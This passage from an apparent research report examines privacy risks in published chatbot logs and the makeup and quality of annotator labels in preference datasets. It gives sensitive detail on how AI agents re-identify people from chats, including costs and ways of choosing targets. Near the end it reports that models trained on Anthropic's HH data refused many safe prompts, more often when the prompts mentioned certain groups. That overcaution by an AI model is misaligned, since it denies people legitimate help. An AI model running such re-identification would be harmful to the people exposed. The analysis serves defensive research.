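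Two of the teams also ran tests in which they knew the right answers. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the direct identifiers from summaries of their posts. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, and the best models identified 47–48% of them. Both tests favour the attacker, since people who advertise their identity online are easier to find, but they show that the agents' confident answers are often right. When the six strongest set-ups in Wen and Li's test were highly confident, 89–97% of their answers were correct.

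Ordinary chats seem to contain fewer identifying clues than interviews about someone's career. Ko and colleagues selected 30 privacy-relevant conversations from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, masked names, email addresses and file paths, and gave them all to an agent, which identified one person. The researchers could confirm the answer because the chats came from a group of at most 12 people. One success in such a small test is weak evidence of how often people in WildChat could be identified. But the agent combined clues from several chats, which is a good reason not to publish identifiers that link them.

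An attacker who already knows the person has an easier task. Marta's landlord knows about the deposit, the flat and the bakery, so he could search the dataset for the dispute and then read what else Marta told the chatbot. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of attack on WildChat, giving the attacker three reworded facts from a conversation. The attacker found the right conversation 97% of the time in the original text, and 82% of the time after a commercial tool had removed the personal information.

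### Text released years ago

In 2023, identifying someone from scattered clues in released chat logs could take a skilled person hours, and few people were worth the effort. Cheap agents remove most of that effort, and they work just as well on files downloaded years ago. If an attacker used a cheap model to pick the 2% of WildChat's IP addresses with the most personal detail, they would have about 4,100 to investigate. Investigating them all would cost at most about $2,000 at Li's price of up to $0.50 each, or about $4,000–$16,000 at the $1–$4 each that Lermen and colleagues paid. A blackmailer, data broker or government could afford that.

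Ko and colleagues tested much older data, the search histories that the internet company AOL published in 2006 with numbers in place of users' names. They discarded histories that named the user outright and selected 40 that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. The agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public records. This shows that people can still be identified from such data after twenty years, but the one-in-four rate can't be generalized to all AOL users because the 40 histories were unusually rich in clues.

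People in a released dataset can become easier to identify over time. Li points out that some interviewees described unpublished papers that will appear later. Models also improve. On 143 of Wen and Li's artificial interviews, a small model from April 2025 identified 42% of the people, while one from July 2026 identified 86–95%, depending on how long it reasoned. The models differ in more than age, so part of the gap may have other causes. Companies that run models can block some of these requests, but anyone can download open-weight models and run them without such limits. Three open-weight models identified 15–28% of all 822 people without searching the web.

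### What models memorise

Models trained on a dataset can also leak personal details from it. After supervised fine-tuning, a model may complete a sentence with a real phone number from its training data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines details that appear only in the model's input, like the landlord's name in Marta's message, and reports that models predicted them with more confidence after fine-tuning than before. Developers therefore can't assume that a name in the input is safe just because the model only learns to write the assistant's replies.

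The number of times a detail appeared poorly predicted whether the model memorised it, so removing duplicates is not enough. The memorisation rate also differed between languages. Larger models revealed more personal information even before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning did not consistently increase the amount revealed by models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

A developer can test directly whether a model leaks personal information from its training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes one such test, which uses emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers repeated each chosen email a different number of times in the training data, fine-tuned two small models, and gave each model the text just before a phone number. They counted a leak only if the model produced every digit correctly. A publisher can run the same test with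 invented phone numbers, which puts nobody at risk.

Memorisation by a model adds little privacy risk when anyone can download the dataset, because an attacker can search the file directly. It matters much more when a model is released but its training data is kept private, or when a publisher deletes someone's chats after others have trained models on them.

### What each remedy protects and what it costs

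Xin and colleagues compared several ways of cleaning WildChat. Their privacy score runs from 0, when a simulated attacker can recover all the information in the original conversation, to 1, when the attacker can recover none. The topic score measures how well the cleaned data preserves the original mix of conversation types. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than assuming all types are equally common. GPT-4o rated the text's coherence from 1 to 5.

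| Method | Privacy | Mix of topics | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.15 | 0.92 | 4.09 |
| Commercial removal of personal information | 0.26 | 0.96 | 3.59 |
| Cleaning and paraphrase by a language model | 0.38 | 0.57 | 3.48 |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 0.46 | 0.92 | 3.51 |
| Synthetic conversations | 0.83 | 0.63 | 3.28 |
| Synthetic, differential privacy with ε = 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 1.86 |
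| Synthetic, differential privacy with ε = 3 | 0.88 | −0.46 | 1.63 |

The commercial tool was barely better than no cleaning. This measure overstates the danger because it counts every fact in a conversation, including harmless ones, but the ranking of the methods is still informative.

Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps most of the facts. In Wen and Li's test on 143 artificial interviews, masking names with Presidio reduced the average success rate from 75% to 62%, and adding paraphrasing reduced it to 46%. Paraphrasing also destroys the users' own wording, which linguists need for their research and developers need for training on realistic prompts.

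Removing details works better if the publisher chooses the ones that help attackers identify people. Wen and Li trained a small model to recognise the passages that had helped attackers, and removing under 3% of the text cut attackers' success rate to 35%. Replacing true details with false ones did about as well (34%), but researchers who study the text would then draw conclusions from invented facts, and an attacker could accuse the wrong person.

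*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents a method that combines suppression with careful rewriting, after first working out which details could identify the particular person. Li, Wen and Li tested it on 53 of the Anthropic interviews whose participants an agent had already identified. After Presidio cleaned the interviews, agents still identified 26 to 40 of the 53 people, depending on the model. They identified 10 to 12 after an older method, in which a language model rewrites the text repeatedly, and 0 to 7 after the new method. The cleaned text kept 72 to 76% of the information that researchers might want, measured as pairs of facts about a person's background and their use of AI.

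This is the most promising result for text that people still need to read. However, Tianshi Li co-wrote both this paper and two of the attack studies, and nobody outside the group ran any of those tests of the defence. With only 53 interviews, even zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of over 5%.

Aggregate statistics protect people much better because the publisher releases counts instead of conversations. A table can show how many users in each country ask about debt, but nobody can use it to train an assistant or check whether the answers were good. Small counts can still identify people, so the publisher should omit a cell with one user in a small state.

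Differential privacy turns this caution into a guarantee. It limits how much one record can affect what the publisher releases. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, M is the publisher's randomised procedure, and S is any set of possible results, then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε gives strong protection. With ε = 0.1, adding Marta's record can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely, but with ε = 3 the factor is 20. Methods for training models usually allow a tiny probability that this limit fails. The usual method for publishing a count adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε, provided each person adds at most one to the count. With ε = 0.5, the count is off by about 2, which doesn't matter if the true number is 4,000 but makes a count of 3 useless. Each further count about the same people weakens the protection. The publisher also has to treat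 all of one user's chats as a single record, or the heaviest users get much less protection than the chosen ε is meant to give.

A model trained on real conversations can write synthetic ones. These lower the risk for each individual, but without differential privacy the model can copy what it memorised. Xin and colleagues could recover 48% of the information in a set of medical notes from synthetic versions. Adding differential privacy gave strong protection but made the text barely coherent. They used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and a newer one would probably write much better text under the same guarantee. But people publish real logs mainly to show what users ask, and no synthetic dataset can be trusted to represent rare or unexpected requests.

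For a public chat log, a sensible default is to leave out user identifiers and browser details, give months instead of exact times, and have a language model remove identifying details beyond names. The publisher should also drop conversations about health, sex or legal trouble unless the dataset's purpose requires them. These removals would mainly hurt researchers who follow individual users or study sensitive requests, and they can use the fuller data under stricter access conditions.

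### Trying to identify people before release

Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers check whether agents can identify people in a dataset before publishing it, since publication is irreversible. The best test subjects are consenting contributors who tell the testers who they are, because the testers can then recognise a wrong answer. The agents should have everything an outsider would have, including all of a person's linked chats, location and timestamps. The testers should use several current models. They should also get an ethics board's approval, because web searches can reveal parts of a private chat to the search company.

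Testing 300 people would cost at most about $1,200 per model at the prices Lermen and colleagues paid. Suppose the agents correctly identify three of them, or 1%. Assuming one person per IP address, that would imply roughly 2,000 identifiable people in a dataset the size of WildChat (95% confidence interval about 400 to 5,900). The true number could be even higher, because people with secrets are less likely to volunteer for the test. After a result like this, the publisher should remove more detail and test again. Even if the agents identify no one, that result applies only to the models tested, so the publisher should leave a wide margin for better models.

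## Measuring how the choice of annotators shapes the labels

Annotators' preferences affect a dataset's labels even when nobody can identify the annotators. This is usually called annotator bias, a term that covers three things: who takes part, how much each person contributes, and how differently people judge the same text. Each needs to be measured separately. For example, recruiting more people does little to reduce the bias if a few of them still do most of the labeling.

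An invented example shows how the three combine. Suppose men flag 20% of messages as harmful, and women flag 30% of the same messages. If men supply 89.1% of the labels, the overall rate is

0.891 × 20% + 0.109 × 30% ≈ 21.1%.

A balanced pool would flag 25%. If men and women flagged at the same rate, the imbalance would not change the overall rate. The formula weights each group by its share of the labels, not by its share of the annotators, so if women were 10.9% of the annotators but did only 5% of the labelling, the rate would fall to 20.5%.

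### What OpenAssistant's survey can tell us

The 89.1% in the example is the share of OpenAssistant's annotators who identify as male, according to Kilcher and colleagues, who also give a median age of 26. Both numbers come from the contributor satisfaction survey, which received 270 replies from more than 13,500 volunteers, or about 2%.

If those 270 people were a random sample, the true share of men would probably be between 85% and 92%. But the survey reached only people on the project's Discord chat server, so it may under-represent Spanish speakers. They supplied much of the data after well-known figures in Spanish machine learning publicised the project, and people who came that way had less reason to join the server.

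It is still reasonable to believe that most volunteers were young men, because people who didn't reply would have to be very different from those who did to change the overall picture. The survey cannot show what share of the labels came from men. It also cannot show that the labels favour men's views, because Kilcher and colleagues don't compare men's labels with women's.

They show that a small number of "power users" supplied a large part of the dataset, and they expect active contributors to have been more likely to answer the survey. If so, the survey may describe the people who supplied much of the data better than it describes the volunteers as a whole.

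A publisher can express this kind of concentration as an effective number of contributors, 1 / Σw², where w is each person's share of the data. A hundred people who contribute equally have an effective number of 100. In Anthropic's red-team data, about 50 of the 324 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so the effective number is at most 77. Publishers can calculate this from account records alone, without collecting demographic data.

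Other projects limited the problem by design. PRISM asked each participant for six conversations. Zhang and colleagues report a median of 19 comparisons per person for PRISM and 67 for Community Alignment. The means are about 18 and 65. Neither dataset seems to depend on a few very active people, since they would have pulled the mean well above the median.

### Error or a difference in values?

Two annotators may disagree because one misread the message or because they hold different values. Clearer instructions reduce mistakes, but when the disagreement comes from different values, removing the minority's labels makes the dataset less accurate.

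Projects usually start with an agreement coefficient, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH workers about 63% of the time. With two replies in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so the coefficient is only about 0.26.

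Chance agreement is higher when a label is rare. Two annotators who each flag a random 20% of messages will agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, the chance-corrected coefficient is 0.375. If they each flagged half the messages, the same 80% agreement would give 0.6. Comparing coefficients from a dataset full of attacks with those from ordinary chats is therefore risky. The coefficient also doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences in values.

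Collecting many more ratings of each item helps measure how the choice of annotators shapes the labels. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, studied 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They collected 40 ratings of each conversation from a pool of 96 people in the United States and India. For about a quarter of the conversations, the raters were almost evenly split, with 15 to 25 votes on each side.

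Most projects collect three to five ratings per item and would not notice such a split. If 16 of the 40 raters call a conversation unsafe, a random three of the 40 will have a majority for "unsafe" 35% of the time. The published label would then depend on which raters happened to be working, even if the pool represented the population perfectly.

Aroyo and colleagues also measured how often two raters from the same group gave different answers to the study's 24 safety questions. Their distance scores work out at these averages per conversation:

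| Pairs of raters | Questions answered differently, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| US women | 1.1 |
| US men | 1.1 |
| Indian women | 1.7 |
| Indian men | 3.1 |

The paper reports that women's ratings were more alike than men's, and that American raters' were more alike than Indian raters'. The gender result calls for caution because, in the paper's table, American men agreed with each other about as much as American women did. The men who differed most were Indian men from one of the two recruitment pools. That pool had only 12 Indian raters, men and women combined, so a few careless or unusual people could account for much of the gap. The two recruitment pools did not differ significantly.

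### DICES: many raters, with demographics

The same team extended this work into a public dataset called DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). *DICES Dataset*, by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, describes its two parts. The first has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations. For the second, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, so every rater contributed equally. The dataset includes every individual answer along with the rater's gender, age group and ethnicity.

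One conversation shows why individual raters' answers are useful. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The history of lynching in the United States makes inattention an unlikely explanation for that gap. A pool of mostly White raters could easily have labelled the conversation safe.

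A trust-and-safety expert also labelled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations only the expert saw a problem, and in 4% only the majority did. The raters may have missed real dangers. But the expert labels came from the team that writes the rating guidelines, so some of the gap probably comes from a stricter standard.

Even a study designed to preserve disagreement has to remove careless raters, and this can change who is represented. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Their tables imply the following losses:

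| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |

The men may have worked less carefully. However, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which analyses the full DICES data, lists unusually frequent disagreement with other raters among the warning signs of careless work. The researchers checked each flagged rater by hand before removing anyone, which should have protected some sincere dissenters. Other projects should at least publish a table like this one and keep the removed labels in a separate file.

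### Separating the person from the group

A simple comparison of groups can mistake one strict annotator for a strict group, especially if that annotator supplied hundreds of labels. A mixed-effects model reduces this risk by estimating individual and group differences together. In simplified form:

rating = α + aᵢ + cⱼ + β × groupᵢ + (γ + gᵢ) × severityⱼ + error

Here α is the overall average, aᵢ is how strict annotator i is in general, and cⱼ is how unsafe conversation j seems to everyone. β is the average difference between groups. γ is how much ratings rise as conversations get worse, and gᵢ is how much annotator i's slope differs from γ. An annotator with a strongly negative gᵢ rates an extreme conversation only slightly worse than a mild one.

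Homan and colleagues fitted several versions of this model to about 101,000 ratings by 252 people, with these results:

- **Ethnicity alone** had no clear effect once the model accounted for other characteristics.
- **Gender alone** probably had some effect (89%), but the chance that the effect was large was only 38%.
- **Ethnicity and gender together** mattered more. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so.
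- **Age** had the clearest effect, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. The text says that each older generation gave about 35% fewer "safe" ratings, and a figure caption says that "unsafe" ratings fell with age. The lynching example fits the text, since 67% of the oldest group and 55% of the youngest called it unsafe.

The results for combined groups are based on few people, as the sample included 24 East Asian raters of either sex and 10 Indigenous raters. The researchers also tried several models before choosing which to report. These findings need to be tested on a second sample.

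The models are more informative about individual annotators. A model using only the identities of the annotator and the conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to only 60.4%. Letting the effect of severity vary by annotator also improved the model's predictions much more than letting ethnicity interact with the other factors (by 39 points against 6 on the paper's measure of predictive fit). A small pool can therefore produce unusual labels even if it meets every demographic quota.

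### Differences in what people prefer

DICES measures judgments of safety. PRISM is a good starting point for studying general preferences because it includes participant profiles. Kirk and colleagues first checked whether different people raise different topics. After controlling for the type of conversation participants were asked to have, they found that 11% of the links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For instance, older people asked more about elections and travel, and participants from every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did. But people from different backgrounds often asked nearly the same question.

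The ranking of models also depended on who participated. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, since the top ten also changed considerably across random samples of 100 participants.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, let each group pick its favourite model, and checked how well other participants liked the choice. Smaller groups more often picked a model that others disliked. In the United States, groups of men picked worse models for the whole population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 White people seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than representative groups, but worse for people who weren't White.

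When the most popular model appeared with three others, it was the participant's first choice 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but participants still preferred another model more than half the time.

Zhang and colleagues measured how preferences vary within countries, using representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies written to express, for example, traditional or secular values. In every country, a substantial share of people fell on each side of both value scales, so setting a quota of annotators for each country doesn't capture the range of views within it.

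The survey probably overstates how much people differ, because each person saw only 20 of the 60 prompts, about seven per value scale. Even if everyone had picked randomly among traditional, balanced and secular replies, most people's averages would have ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a peak in the middle. The real results also peak in the middle. Comparing each person's answers on two halves of the prompts would show how much of the spread is stable.

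The Community Alignment dataset allows a more direct check because at least 10 annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts. In HH and PRISM, only one person judged each prompt, so an unusual label could reflect the person or the prompt.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports the largest of these studies, HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States talked to two anonymous models at once and compared them. Across 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

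This makes OpenAssistant's median age of 26 seem to matter at least as much as its male majority, although HUMAINE did not study gender, so its results cannot be used to compare the two. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate statistically, so chance could move them several places. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that open-ended chats rarely give people a reason to judge safety. The age differences in HUMAINE are therefore differences in general taste, and they provide little evidence about who would flag a harmful message.

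### Annotators who contradict themselves

People often answer the same question differently when asked again. In the study by Aroyo and colleagues, 19 raters came back after four months and judged some of the same conversations again. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. The paper gives counts instead of rates, so it is hard to tell how inconsistent the raters were, but some of the disagreement between people may come from this inconsistency rather than from different values.

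Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same problem in PRISM. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of these (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers argue that this person had no real preference, and they put 25 of 44 contradictions about identical exchanges in the same category. In another 14, they think people made up their minds on the spot, depending on what they noticed.

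Some of these cases may have arisen simply because PRISM participants saw several replies side by side. An ordinary greeting might have scored well next to a bad reply and poorly next to a good one. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. For that to be right, the 136 inconsistent pairs would have to differ by almost 59 points on average, yet the 44 identical ones differed by an average of 35.

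In a second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency shifts labels in one direction. The difference may partly be an effect of the scale, because someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

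They also tested whether demographics, ideology or personality predicted who would be inconsistent, and found no moderate or large effects. A more balanced pool of annotators is therefore unlikely to fix the inconsistency, and a publisher can't screen for it with a questionnaire about these traits.

People's general views seem steadier than their ratings of models. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although it is easy to agree with one's own words, and 47% made edits. Participants also rated four models and then ranked them in the same session. The top-rated model also ranked first only 68.8% of the time.

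An annotator's state at the time could be one reason for such changes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), proposes that tired or distressed annotators may reward different replies, such as more comforting ones. These effects average out if annotators' states vary randomly around normal, but not if a whole workforce is under strain. Suppose 70% of rested annotators prefer reply A but only 50% of strained ones do, and half of all labels come from strained people. The dataset will show 60% support for A, however many labels the project collects.

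This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and the paper reports no measured effect. Public datasets are poorly suited to detecting one because, although some include timestamps, they usually don't record workloads, breaks or what the annotator had just read.

A project can measure much of this by giving all annotators the same 100 messages and repeating ten of them in a later session. The shared messages show how people differ, and the repeats show how often the same person gives a different answer. The number of people matters more than the number of labels. If individual flag rates within each group typically vary by 15 percentage points, detecting the gap between 20% and 30% in the opening example takes about 40 men and 40 women.

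### Reweighting a lopsided pool

A project team that knows each annotator's demographic group can correct the imbalance afterwards by weighting the labels. Each label's weight is the annotator's group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the labels. In the opening example, a woman's label gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.109 ≈ 4.6 and a man's gets 0.5 / 0.891 ≈ 0.56. The weighted flag rate is 25%, as in a balanced pool.

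The correction makes the estimate less precise because it gives a lot of weight to the labels of a few women. A thousand labels weighted this way contain about as much information as 390 unweighted ones. The correction also assumes that the women who took part judge like those who didn't. Women who volunteer for a machine-learning project might judge differently, and weighting can't correct for that.

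Petrova and colleagues use a more elaborate version. For each AI model, they estimate an overall score plus separate adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The method pulls the adjustments towards zero where there is little data, then weights them by census shares. It adds the adjustments, so it would miss an effect that appears only in a combination of groups, like those Homan and colleagues report.

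Simulating the missing annotators with a language model is cheaper than recruiting them, but it doesn't work well yet. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and conversations and asked it to rank the models as that participant would. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Collecting a profile for each person may also be unnecessary if the goal is one model for everyone. When PRISM-X participants compared first replies without knowing which model wrote them, they chose a model tuned to their own past ratings 31.8% of the time, one tuned on everybody's ratings 28.5% of the time, and the untuned model 22% of the time. Kirk and colleagues credit most of the gain to diverse feedback, but they didn't train a model on a narrow pool for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much the diversity helped.

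### How merging hides dissent

Reweighting is possible only if the individual labels survive, and many projects merge them before release. Kilcher and colleagues illustrate OpenAssistant's ranked-pairs method with three annotators. Two rank the replies A, B, C, and one ranks them B, A, C. The votes on each pair come out like this:

- A beats C by 3 to 0.
- B beats C by 3 to 0.
- A beats B by 2 to 1.

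These results don't conflict, so the merged ranking is A, B, C, exactly as if all three people had agreed.

A reward model trained on the merged ranking learns only that A is better than B. If it were trained on the individual votes, it would move toward a 2/3 probability that a person prefers A, which is a score difference of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With only the merged ranking, the scores keep moving apart for as long as training continues.

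Merging labels by majority vote does little harm if the dissenter made a mistake. If the dissenters usually belong to the same small group, merging removes almost all of that group's views from the labels. In a pool that is 10.9% women, three randomly chosen annotators include at least two women only 3.3% of the time. On questions that divide men and women completely, women would cast 10.9% of the votes but decide 3.3% of the results.

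The simplest remedy is to publish the vote counts beside the merged ranking. This doesn't require annotators' names or demographics, and developers can train on the proportion of votes.

### Individual labels and annotators' privacy

Vote counts don't show whether the same annotators are repeatedly outvoted. Checking this requires an identifier for each annotator, and comparing groups also requires demographics. These details put annotators at risk of being identified. The US study in DICES retained 104 raters, and its two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups make 30 combinations, with an average of about three or four people in each. A colleague who knows that someone took part could probably work out which answers that person gave, including their views on race and politics.

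PRISM's more detailed profiles increase the risk that participants could be identified. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' names with codes, checked for personal information and prohibited attempts to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that risks remain. PRISM-X then linked a second round of answers to the same profiles, which is useful for research but gives an attacker more information for identifying participants.

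Hiding details about raters can also make results harder to interpret. To protect four Middle Eastern or North African raters, Homan and colleagues merged them with three others into a category called "Other". That category showed the largest difference of any ethnic group, with raters estimated to be 2.6 times as likely as White raters not to call a conversation safe. It is impossible to tell what this difference means, because the seven raters were combined only because there were too few of them and have little else in common.

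With a random code for each annotator and no demographics, researchers can calculate each annotator's share of the labels, measure how often annotators contradict themselves, and fit a model with a separate slope for each person. Most publishers should release at least that much. If annotators also wrote messages, the publisher should give them a separate code for their writing so that strangers can't link their ratings to their conversations. The publisher can release group results only as totals and share full profiles only with researchers who accept conditions.

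Annotators should be able to refuse any demographic question, as they could in DICES, where 44 raters gave no ethnicity. Missing answers weaken the analysis, but forcing people to answer would probably lead some of them to answer falsely or drop out.

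## Auditing what the preference labels reward

A dataset with varied annotators, careful moderators and no personal data can still teach a model to behave badly. A preference label records only which of two replies someone liked better. If both replies are bad, the label still marks one as preferred, and the file has no warning that both are bad.

Suppose the site had offered Marta two different letters, one threatening to tell the landlord's employer about his drinking and the other to break his windows. If she had to choose, she would probably pick the first, and the dataset would list something close to blackmail as the preferred reply.

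A reward model can't correct this, because it learns only from the difference between two scores. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 imply a 69% chance that a person prefers the first reply, but so do scores of −8.8 and −9.6. Training therefore never sets a score above which a reply counts as good. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies makes the problem worse, because it trains the assistant to write letters like Marta's.

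### What HH workers chose as harmless

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked how often this happened in the red-team half of HH, where workers compared two replies to an attack. They read 400 conversations to develop three categories. Then they sorted a random tenth of the 42,000 conversations ending in the reply that workers had judged less harmful, about 4,200 in all:

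- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The assistant declined for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The assistant was harmless only because it failed. It wrote nonsense, repeated the question or said that it didn't understand.
- **Harmful (43.7%).** The assistant gave the attacker what they wanted or insulted a minority, and the other reply was worse.

In one conversation, a self-described detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The rejected reply suggests accusing the man of a second killing, while the preferred reply asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to choose from instead. If the sample is representative, about 18,000 of the preferred replies in this half of HH are harmful.

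With 4,200 conversations, chance could move the 11.8% by only about one percentage point. The labels are a larger source of uncertainty, because the researchers assigned them themselves and gave each conversation only one. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, the agreement coefficient was 0.50, which corresponds to matching labels about 70% of the time. They disagreed, for example, about whether a reply that called Black Lives Matter too confrontational was harmful or acceptable. Acceptable replies were still a small minority in both rounds, with totals of 54 and 60, although the second round's counts add up to 413, so at least one of them is a misprint.

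The categories also fit some conversations badly. Workers had no definition of harm, and a few of their "attacks" were questions such as what one would write with alphabet soup. An ordinary answer to that question isn't a refusal, a failure or a harmful reply. Such prompts are probably too rare to change the overall results, but they count as much as questions about violent crime.

Anthropic asked the workers which of two replies from a weak model was worse, and they did as asked. The mistake is to treat the less harmful reply as harmless. A project can prevent this by also collecting a label for whether each reply is safe. For BeaverTails, a later preference dataset built on Anthropic's red-team prompts, annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe in 14 categories, then ranked the answers. They marked about 45% of the preferred answers as harmful, so the dataset has much the same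 problem as HH, but its users can see which answers to leave out. Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" votes serve a similar purpose if the publisher keeps them in the release.

### What models learned from those choices

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older models (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B) on HH. They chose these models because none had gone through extensive safety training, so any caution would come from the dataset. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

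The researchers trained three versions of each model. One learned from only the helpful half of HH, and another from all of it. For the third, they removed every example whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested all the versions on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones, and collected 25 replies to each prompt.

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts | Difference in points |
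|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful half | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.0 |
| | All of HH | 33.74% | 61.24% | 27.5 |
| | Identity terms removed | 23.18% | 49.18% | 26.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful half | 0.08% | 1.40% | 1.3 |
| | All of HH | 16.00% | 44.24% | 28.2 |
| | Identity terms removed | 17.17% | 39.34% | 22.2 |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful half | 0.13% | 0.98% | 0.9 |
| | All of HH | 25.95% | 62.54% | 36.6 |
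| | Identity terms removed | 21.41% | 59.30% | 37.9 |

Training on all of HH made the models refuse many more unsafe prompts, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. For example, the full-HH version of Pythia responded to a prompt about how to terminate a contract with an apology for not understanding the question.

That reply counts as a refusal because the researchers detected refusals by searching for key phrases such as "I'm sorry". This method can't distinguish a model that declines requests because they are harmful from one that has learned to give confused replies. Since 44.5% of the preferred replies in the sample were failures, some of the apparent gain in safety probably comes from models learning to fail. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the full GPT-2 version's replies, compared with 0.1% of the helpful-only version's. A phrase search can also miss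 refusals that are worded differently, or count an apology before a harmful answer as a refusal.

A separate test suggests that the gain was partly real. The researchers gave the models the openings of toxic sentences from the web and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier. With 25 attempts per opening, the helpful-only GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 54% of the openings, compared with 16% for GPT-2 trained on all of HH.

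Refusal rates differed between groups. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe XSTest prompts about discrimination. The full-HH version of GPT-2 refused 92% of the time when the prompt mentioned African Americans and 88% for Hispanic people, but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". This roughly follows the training data, where "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-team half and "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpful half. A model can therefore learn to treat any mention of some groups as a warning sign. It is then most likely to give useless answers to the people whom the safety training was partly meant to protect.

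The filtered version tested this explanation, with mixed results. Filtering lowered refusals of safe prompts for GPT-2 and OPT, but raised them slightly for Pythia, from 16.00% to 17.17%. All three models refused fewer *unsafe* prompts after filtering. Filtering hardly changed how well GPT-2 and OPT separated the two kinds of prompt (last column of the table), and it made Pythia worse at separating them. The filter removed 6,724 examples, about 4% of the training data, and many of them were presumably racist attacks that had taught the models to refuse. A control model, trained with 6,724 randomly chosen examples removed instead, would have helped to separate the effect of identity terms from the effect of less training on attacks.

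Chehbouni and colleagues did not present the filtered dataset as an improvement, and a publisher shouldn't treat it as one. A publisher would do better to add ordinary conversations about the groups that appear mainly in attacks.

Chehbouni and colleagues also looked at 100 influential papers that cite HH. About half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often describing it as an unavoidable result of making models safe. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that poor data causes some of this trade-off. That is plausible, given how many of the preferred replies were failures, but showing it would require repeating the experiment on a dataset of good refusals.

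### Finding rewarded traits without guessing them first

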